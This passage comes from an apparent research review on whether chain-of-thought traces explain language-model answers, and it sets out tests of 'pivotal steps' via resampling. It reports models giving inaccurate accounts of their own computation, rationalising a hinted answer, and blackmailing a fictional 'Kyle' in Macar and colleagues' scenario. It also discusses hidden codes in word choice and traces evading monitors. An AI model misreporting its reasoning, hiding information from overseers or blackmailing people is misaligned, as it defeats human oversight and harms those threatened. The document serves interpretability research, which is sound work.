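Levy and colleagues argue that people misread traces by taking them for an account of the model's reasoning. They propose treating the tokens as the state of a computation, which is the information a process needs to continue. A chess position is a state in this sense. The players need almost nothing else to choose their next moves, but many different games lead to the same position, and the position doesn't show what either player was thinking.

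One mistake, in their view, is to assume that a trace is complete. The program for Catalan numbers could work out two numbers per round and write down only the second. Its trace would be 1, 5 and then the answer 42, without the 2 and the 14. A pivotal step can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose the model settles on decimal at the first token that distinguishes this plan from the alternatives. Then whatever favoured decimal happened within a single round of computation, and the trace shows only the resulting token.

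The other mistake is to assume that the model uses words with the same meanings a reader would give them. The program that adds ten to every number shows that the meanings can differ, and Levy and colleagues suggest that even "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else.

These examples show what is possible, but language models may not behave this way. Models learn from an enormous amount of human text, which Levy and colleagues say may bias them towards using words with their ordinary meaning, though they leave the question open. The experiments with shared traces and altered carries, described earlier, suggest that models do use words this way, at least for mathematics.

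A discussion under 1a3orn's LessWrong post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) addresses the same question. One commenter points out that a model can write "a firm plan", "a robust plan", "a sound plan" and so on, and that a choice among eight such words could encode three bits of information without any reader noticing. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning. A model that has learned the differences has little reason to build a second code on top of them, and researchers who tried to teach models hidden codes found it difficult. This makes a hidden code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

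### The dispute over explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make the broadest case against reading traces as explanations. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. In their view, a trace can be trusted as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on the reasons it gives, and it leaves out no relevant cause.

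A pivotal step does well on the second condition, since resampling has shown that the answer depends on it. But Barez and colleagues point out that a trace can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, because other causes may be missing from it. In one of their examples, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides without mentioning the mistake. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When asked how it did the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

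They suggest that such gaps arise because a network can pursue several routes to an answer at once, while a text has to present one line of argument. If one route is blocked, another can take over. In their example, a model finding the square root of 144 still answers 12 when someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace.

That example is also a weak point in the argument, because a model hardly needs a trace to find the square root of 144. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, argues the case for harder tasks. If a model can't do a calculation within a single round, it must pass intermediate results through the text in some form. The small multiplication model described earlier, for example, failed on large numbers unless it could write the digits down.

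Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different parts of the trace. A model that needs a result later has to write it down, but it can follow a plan without recording what the alternatives were or why it chose that plan over them. The necessity argument therefore gives good grounds for trusting routine steps, such as the decimal calculation in sentences 14 to 32, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the text explains a pivotal step such as sentence 13.

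Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A doctor can check a model's diagnosis against textbook reasoning even if the model reached it by recalling a similar case. Similarly, a reader can check that the decimal method is valid without knowing why the model chose it. This helps the reader judge whether the answer is right, but not whether the model will choose the same method next time.

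### Models trained on wrong traces

If a model needs the content of its trace, training it on traces with the wrong content should damage its answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this on questions to be answered from a given passage. For example, one passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, with dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at a certain university. A fixed procedure generated the traces. Correct traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. Incorrect traces gave the wrong type and the wrong fact, but were always followed by the correct answer.

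The table shows how many test questions each model answered correctly after training.

| Questions | Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
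| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on incorrect traces sometimes did better than those trained on correct ones and sometimes worse. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a trace doesn't have to be correct to be useful in training. However, in all cases except one, models trained on answers only came within four percentage points of the best result. This suggests a simpler explanation, that these tasks hardly required a trace and a model could learn to ignore what it had written. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where even incorrect traces raised accuracy from 3.4% to 20.3%, so most of the benefit did not depend on correct content.

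The models' traces were also less wrong than the ones they had learned from. After training on incorrect facts, Qwen3-1.7B still picked out the right fact in 57% of its traces on CoTemp QA. Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers in the models trained on incorrect traces, and concluded that the two are independent. But failing to find a link is not evidence that none exists, and the result for Llama-3.2-1B was close to significant (p is about 0.09).

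In related work, small networks that learned to solve mazes from scratch also stayed accurate after training on swapped traces. Together, the experiments show that a model can produce a plausible trace and a correct answer with little connection between them, but not that reasoning models do this on problems they can't solve without a trace.

A survey of 100 people for the same study shows that a trace can seem to explain a model's conclusion when it doesn't. Each participant saw one kind of trace and rated it on a five-point scale. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, people gave 4.86 to the correct traces from the fixed procedure and 3.31 to traces by DeepSeek-R1. But the procedure had assembled its traces from a template, so they couldn't reveal how any model had reached its conclusion. The ratings measure how convincing an explanation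 is, and people can't tell from the text alone whether it is true.

### Illegible traces

Some traces contain passages that nobody can read as an explanation. In a chemistry problem, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" shortly before answering. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then wrote coherent final responses. Claude models' traces were much more legible.

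The results for R1 may be due more to the software running the model than to the model itself. The original experiment ran R1 through Targon, a company that hosts open-weight models. In *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated it through another company, Novita, with the same 100 science questions and the same automatic grader. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original traces had scored 7 or more. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. This suggests that Targon's version of R1 was faulty, though there was no official version left to compare it with. The original author accepted that the setup had contaminated the results for R1, but thought the results for QwQ were less likely to be affected.

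Software faults don't explain every case. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small R1 models on mathematics. Several training setups, especially those with a high temperature, produced accurate models whose traces contained nonsensical tokens. OpenAI's o3 has also written passages that repeat words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" many times.

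1a3orn discusses several possible causes of the strange words. The model may be developing a more efficient language of its own, much as o3 came to use "watchers" for people who might read its trace. If so, removing the words should hurt its accuracy badly. Or the words may be by-products of training. Reinforcement learning makes every token in a successful solution a little more likely, including a pointless repetition that happened to follow good reasoning, just as an athlete might keep wearing the socks from a winning game. In that case, removing the words should make little difference. Or they may express nothing but still help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought by pushing the old text further back. The post also lists deliberate obfuscation and gradual drift.

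The original study of illegible traces ran a test of this kind on QwQ, cutting each trace where the text became illegible and forcing the model to answer. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. But the cut also removed any readable calculations between the strange words. If a trace reads "43 + 29 is 72, marinade marinade, and 72 + 86 is 158", losing the second sum could explain the whole effect. Deleting only the strange words would be a better test, although a model may also do worse simply because the edited text is unusual.

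Whether illegible text helps also depends on what it is compared with. nostalgebraist argues that it didn't help R1 compared with writing legibly. On questions where the original traces were highly illegible on average, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the new run. The illegible text might still have been better than no further text, but nostalgebraist did not test that.

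Resampling can measure the influence of an illegible passage, because the experimenter only has to count final answers. If it showed that the passage raised the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 80%, the passage would be a pivotal step, but reading it would still explain nothing. The filter for meaning would also work poorly, since two nonsense passages have no meanings to compare.

### Predicting the answer before a pivotal step

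A readable step may also fail to explain the answer if the network had already selected that answer and then wrote reasons to match. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry prompt that included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4, but an analysis of its activations indicated that the answer came from the hint rather than the derivation.

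The probes in *Reasoning Theater*, described at the start, could often predict the answer to a general-knowledge question well before the text showed a conclusion. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had settled on an answer, and found that the probes also worked on kinds of problems that weren't in their training data. These results don't establish that pivotal steps are often just for show.

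For pivotal steps found by resampling, this inference fails. Suppose 52% of the rollouts from a prefix end in one answer and 48% in another. No probe that reads the activations at that point can predict the answer correctly more than 52% of the time on average, because the answer depends on random draws that haven't happened yet. If a probe is right 95% of the time at some point in a set of traces, the answers must already be nearly certain there, so a later step can rarely change them. Accurate early predictions and large jumps under resampling can both be common, but they have to occur in different traces or at different points in the same trace.

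With forced answering, making a decision and only writing down a result can appear at the same point, because a probe may predict a result before the model writes it down. Resampling just before and just after the commitment boundary would show whether the model made a decision there or only wrote down a result it would have reached anyway.

### Probes for importance

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) looked for signs of the choice inside the network. It trained small probes on the model's activations to predict a sentence's importance, as measured by resampling. A reliable probe would make most of the resampling rollouts unnecessary. The paper also infers that importance scores reflect the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement.

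That is plausible, but a probe could beat chance just by recognising planning sentences, because they have higher counterfactual importance on average than calculations. A fair test would compare the probe with one that sees only the type and position of the sentence.

The text alone is an unreliable guide to which steps matter, as it was for the sufficient cores in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. Du and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge couldn't pick out the consequential steps precisely. Models they trained for the task did reasonably well on traces with wrong answers but poorly on traces with correct ones. Even a perfect probe for importance would only show where a choice matters, not why the model made it.

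### How well do activations predict the value of a token?

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* examines the choice more directly by comparing the tokens a model could have written at the same point. The researchers took 500 math problems of medium difficulty for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. In one trace per problem, they picked a position where the next token was highly uncertain and listed every candidate with a probability of at least 1%, about five per position. They then drew 128 rollouts after each candidate and defined the candidate's value as the share of rollouts with correct answers.

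The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Much of this is sampling noise. If five candidates all had a true value of 90%, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by about 6 points on average, and at a true value of 50% by about 10. But noise can't explain all of the variation, since none of the researchers' 5,000 simulations without real differences had as much variation as the data. So some choices matter, but most of these positions are far from pivotal, even though the next token was highly uncertain.

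They then trained probes to predict which candidates had the higher value. They tested whether the probe ranked the better candidate higher in each pair at least 8 points apart.

| Model | Best probe | Model's own token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 48.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 50.9 |

Guessing would score 50, so the probes did only slightly better than chance. Even these scores are probably a little too high, since each is the best of several hundred combinations of layer, type of activation and probe size. But noise in the estimated values will have reversed some pairs, which no probe could get right. For Qwen3-1.7B, a random choice has a success rate 3.55 percentage points lower on average than the best candidate, and the probe's choice is 3.23 points lower, so the probe recovers about 9% of what a perfect choice would gain over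 a random one.

The researchers also used a probe to choose tokens while the model was writing. On 100 problems not used to train the probe, up to 64 such choices per trace raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.6 to 8.3 points). Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%, which is 2.7 points lower than with the probe.

The last column of the table is more relevant to why a model writes a particular token. At these highly uncertain positions, the tokens that the model was more likely to write were hardly more likely to lead to a correct answer. (At somewhat less uncertain positions, the score for the model's own probabilities was 54.9, so they were slightly informative there.) The probes suggest that the activations contain a little information about which token is better, but the model's choice barely reflects it. So when a token at a highly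 uncertain position turns out to be pivotal, the fact that it led to the right answer is a poor explanation of why the model wrote it.

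## How can one test whether pivotal steps explain a trace?

Researchers have tested parts of the optimistic view, but mostly on different traces and different models. Testing the whole view would require finding the pivotal steps of one trace and then checking whether those steps are enough to produce the outcome, whether the model can reach that outcome without them, and whether anything else in the trace matters. Most of the ideas needed for this are older than reasoning models.

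### Earlier tests of explanations

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for programs that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is favourable. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the program's chosen label given the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that supposedly explain the choice. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

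A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the program's confidence. Its sufficiency is close to zero, because those words alone produce about the same confidence as the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues also calculated both measures for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, removing the words that one explanation method ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, and removing random words lowered it by 0.058. Nearly a third of the drop would therefore have occurred with random words.

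Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied similar tests to the inside of a network. They found 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. But a network can contain two circuits that each perform the whole task, so someone who finds only one will seem to have explained everything. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still performed alike.

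A smaller circuit matched the intact model even more closely than the 26-head circuit did, but removing a few of its heads at random showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed that test but failed when the researchers searched for the most damaging heads to remove, with differences of up to 3.09 on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns such checks into a general method. A hypothesis states which parts of a network matter and what they represent. The experimenter replaces the activations of all the other parts at once with activations from random inputs. The activations of the important parts are swapped for ones from inputs where those parts should represent the same thing, according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. To apply this method to a trace, one would reword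 the pivotal steps and resample all the others together.

### Fixing the question and choosing the steps

The researcher should decide what the explanation is about before drawing any rollouts. For the hexadecimal trace, the question might be why the model answered 19 rather than 20. In the blackmail scenario, which sentences are pivotal depends on how the researcher sorts the outcomes. Macar and colleagues distinguish veiled threats from explicit blackmail, in which the model makes clear that it will itself expose Kyle. A sentence that turns a veiled threat into explicit blackmail is pivotal under this scheme, but wouldn't be if both counted as blackmail.

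The researcher also needs to fix the number of steps and the pass mark in advance, since any trace passes if enough of it is kept. For example, they might allow five sentences out of 144 and require those five to recover 90% of the trace's effect. They also need to draw traces at random from those with the outcome in question, because a trace picked for its impressive jump is weak evidence about other traces.

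The researcher then resamples after every sentence and splits the rollouts as described earlier, using one half to choose the pivotal steps and the other to measure them. All later tests use new rollouts.

### Keeping the pivotal steps

To test sufficiency, the experimenter restarts the model from the prompt. Near where the first pivotal step appeared in the original trace, the experimenter samples a batch of next sentences and keeps one that means the same as that step. The model then continues until the next pivotal step is due, and the experimenter repeats the sampling. After the last pivotal step, the model writes without intervention until it gives an answer.

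If $p_{\text{prompt}}$ is the rate of the original answer from the prompt alone, $p_{\text{full}}$ the rate with the full trace in place, and $p_{\text{kept}}$ the rate with only the pivotal steps kept, then

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{p_{\text{kept}}-p_{\text{prompt}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

Selecting finished traces that happen to contain the pivotal steps would be easier, but it would mix the effect of the steps with the effect of the text before them. Suppose a solution can begin in two equally common ways. After the first beginning, the model writes the pivotal step 40% of the time and reaches the answer in 90% of those traces. After the second, it writes the step only 5% of the time and reaches the answer in 50% of those traces. Among finished traces with the step, the first beginning is eight times as common, so the answer rate is 86%. Weighting both beginnings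 equally gives 70%.

Sometimes the model doesn't write the step. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, the model can hardly write that two results conflict before it has written 20. The researcher should report how often this happens instead of dropping those attempts, because a step that makes sense only after certain earlier sentences can't explain the trace without them.

### An invented example

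Suppose that a researcher draws 200 rollouts in each of four conditions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What stays in place | Answer rate | Standard error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0% |
| Prompt and random steps | 0.45 | 0.035 | 23% |
| Prompt and equally many pivotal steps | 0.80 | 0.028 | 77% |
| Prompt and full trace | 0.95 | 0.015 | 100% |

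The pivotal steps recover (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 77% of the trace's effect, and the random steps recover 23%. All the rates in the formula are estimates, so these shares have standard errors of about 5 and 7 percentage points.

The pivotal steps clearly matter more than random ones, since the answer rates differ by 35 points, nearly eight times the standard error of that difference. But keeping the pivotal steps still leaves the answer rate 15 points below that of the full trace, a gap of almost five standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share recovered is 67% to 86%, entirely below a pass mark of 90%. The pivotal steps account for most of the effect, but the strong form of the optimistic view is false for this trace.

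The researcher can then look for the missing 15 points using the rollouts already available from the original prefix that ends with the last pivotal step. If 95% of these rollouts give the answer, the missing contribution is in the earlier text that the researcher resampled. If only 80% do, it is in the text after the last pivotal step.

These standard errors assume that each rollout has its own resampled text and, in the second row, its own random selection of steps. A single random selection might include an unusually good step, and 200 rollouts from it wouldn't reveal that. The share is also meaningless if the trace hardly changes the answer rate. If the prompt alone already gave an answer rate of 0.90, the trace would add only 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.6.

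### Removing the pivotal steps

To test whether the pivotal steps are necessary, the experimenter starts with the original trace and resamples repeatedly until the content of each pivotal step no longer reappears, as when measuring resilience.

If the answer rate in the invented example fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the model would depend on the content of these steps. If it fell only to 0.90, the model would have another way to reach the answer, but the steps could still have affected the original trace. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that had been copying the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

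Repeated rewriting may also disrupt the model, regardless of what content it removes. The researcher should therefore remove the same number of other steps in the same way and compare the two drops.

### Varying the remaining steps together

An average answer rate can hide the influence of the other steps. Suppose the researcher makes 20 versions of the text up to the last pivotal step, keeping the pivotal steps but varying the rest, and draws ten rollouts from each. If the rest doesn't matter, every version has the same true answer rate of 80%, and the measured rates will differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If half of the versions have a true rate of 60% and half have a rate of 100%, the average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is about 23 points. This difference would be easy to detect with 20 versions.

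The researcher should vary the remaining steps together, because testing them one at a time would miss steps that can stand in for each other.

The experiment on GPT-2 suggests that random variation may not be enough either. A researcher can examine the versions with the lowest answer rates, look for something they lack, and test whether adding it to the kept steps closes the gap. The search must end with fresh rollouts, because some versions will have low rates by chance.

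### Random, nearby and answer-stating steps

Each sentence of a trace may slightly favour the answer the trace reached. In the example, even random steps raised the rate of that answer from 0.30 to 0.45. Without the comparison with random steps, the researcher would attribute the whole increase above 0.30 to the pivotal steps.

Random steps are still too easy a comparison if the pivotal steps come late in the trace, where results have accumulated. The researcher should therefore also pick a substitute for each pivotal step from within about five sentences of it, preferably one of similar length and type. If these substitutes recovered 70% instead of 23%, most of the pivotal steps' apparent advantage would come from their position.

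The researcher has to remove any step that states the answer, because the model could simply copy it, and has to remove it from the full trace too so that the comparison is fair. This is easy for "the answer is 19" but harder for decisions. "The plan is to threaten Kyle" nearly states the outcome, but it may also be the step where the model decided on blackmail. It is probably best to report the results both with and without such sentences.

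### Why the replacements should be on-policy

Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it comes from another source. Off-policy text is much easier to produce, but the model may react to its strangeness rather than its content, or ignore it.

Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or whistleblowing. Each sentence expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's traces or the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual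 importance in each trace, then compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
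| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but stuck to its plan. The model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as most of the others. In the blackmail scenario, however, it mainly acknowledged them more often, and it changed its plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. Final outcomes differed more. Off-policy sentences hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing on average, while resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions.

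Being on-policy may not be the only reason for the difference. A resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular idea the model has just produced, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" fits almost anywhere. Resampling can also produce a sentence of doubt only where the model has some tendency to express doubt, so the resampled sentences may have come disproportionately from points where it was already uncertain. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences. These were still less effective than resampled ones, so choosing likely words is apparently not enough to match the effect of resampling.

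The result partly reversed on MATH problems. Resampled sentences had no effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones and 22% to 24% for the other two kinds, but they had the largest average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Off-policy text could therefore understate a step's influence in one domain and overstate it in another, which is a good reason to use resampled text in both.

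### Predicting behaviour on altered prompts

The tests so far measure what the model does with the pivotal steps, but the optimistic view is about what a reader can learn from them. Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it helps someone predict a model's output. To test this for a trace, every reader would see the original prompt, the model's original answer and an altered prompt. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see the pivotal steps, a third the same number of random steps, and a fourth the whole trace. Each reader would then estimate how likely the model is to give a certain answer to the altered prompt.

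*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar comparison, in which a predictor makes a forecast first without an explanation and then with one. The predictor should see the original answer both times, because otherwise an explanation could help just by revealing it. Predictors can be people or language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. People who forecast from the pivotal steps should not have already seen the whole trace, so separate groups are safer.

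An altered prompt can add or remove evidence, change what the user says about the question, or include a hint, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). For the hexadecimal problem, one could change the first digit. The shortcut of counting four bits per digit gives the right answer for A6666, which has 20 bits, but fails for 16666, which has only 17. Someone who has read sentence 13 knows that the model can switch from the shortcut to converting to decimal, but not how often it does. Predicting that might require pivotal steps from several traces.

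Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, show how hard such a test can be to pass. Their automated system finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures across 30 responses whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. A second model reads the original transcript and predicts whether a given edit changes the behaviour. Some predictors could use tools that read the first model's activations, but none did better than a predictor with only the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. A list of pivotal steps could have the same weakness.

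An appendix to the accompanying paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), tests the models' own explanations with five readers. Explanations from the original models didn't improve the readers' predictions. After training, the models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation's effect can depend on who reads it, so a test of pivotal steps should also use several readers.

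With 30 responses per prompt, a measured rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the altered prompts should include some that change the model's behaviour a lot. A strong reader may also succeed by solving the altered problem itself, so problems that the model sometimes gets wrong are more informative than problems it always solves.

### The cost

Most of the rollouts go to finding the pivotal steps, which takes 14,400 for a trace of 144 sentences. The sufficiency test takes another 1,000 if it includes nearby steps as a fifth condition. The necessity test and its control take 400, the completeness test takes 200, and sampling 30 responses to each of 20 altered prompts takes 600. The total is 16,600 rollouts.

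On-policy replacements require extra computation. If the model writes a pivotal step 2% of the time, getting that step takes 50 attempts on average. In traces like those in *Thought Anchors*, with about 29 tokens per sentence, these attempts use roughly 1,460 tokens, or a third of a full trace, for each such step in each rollout. Macar and colleagues name computation as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model in real time.

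A researcher could avoid most of the first 14,400 rollouts by shortlisting 20 sentences and resampling just before and just after each one, which takes 4,000 rollouts. AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues, could supply the shortlist with little compute, since the number of network runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of units. But it could miss a sentence after which the model might easily have gone another way.

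### What a pass would leave unexplained

Even if the pivotal steps of a trace pass all of these tests, the model may still have done most of its reasoning in the routine calculations. The sufficiency test cannot rule this out, because the model writes those calculations again in every rollout.

The tests also don't explain why the model wrote the pivotal steps. Resampling always uses the same prompt, so a hint in that prompt can influence every rollout without anyone noticing. The prediction test would reveal this only if one of the altered prompts happened to leave out the hint, and transplanting the trace would reveal it only if someone already suspected the hint and chose a prompt without it. Finally, the result applies to only one trace, because the model may reach the same answer to the same prompt by another method, with different pivotal steps.
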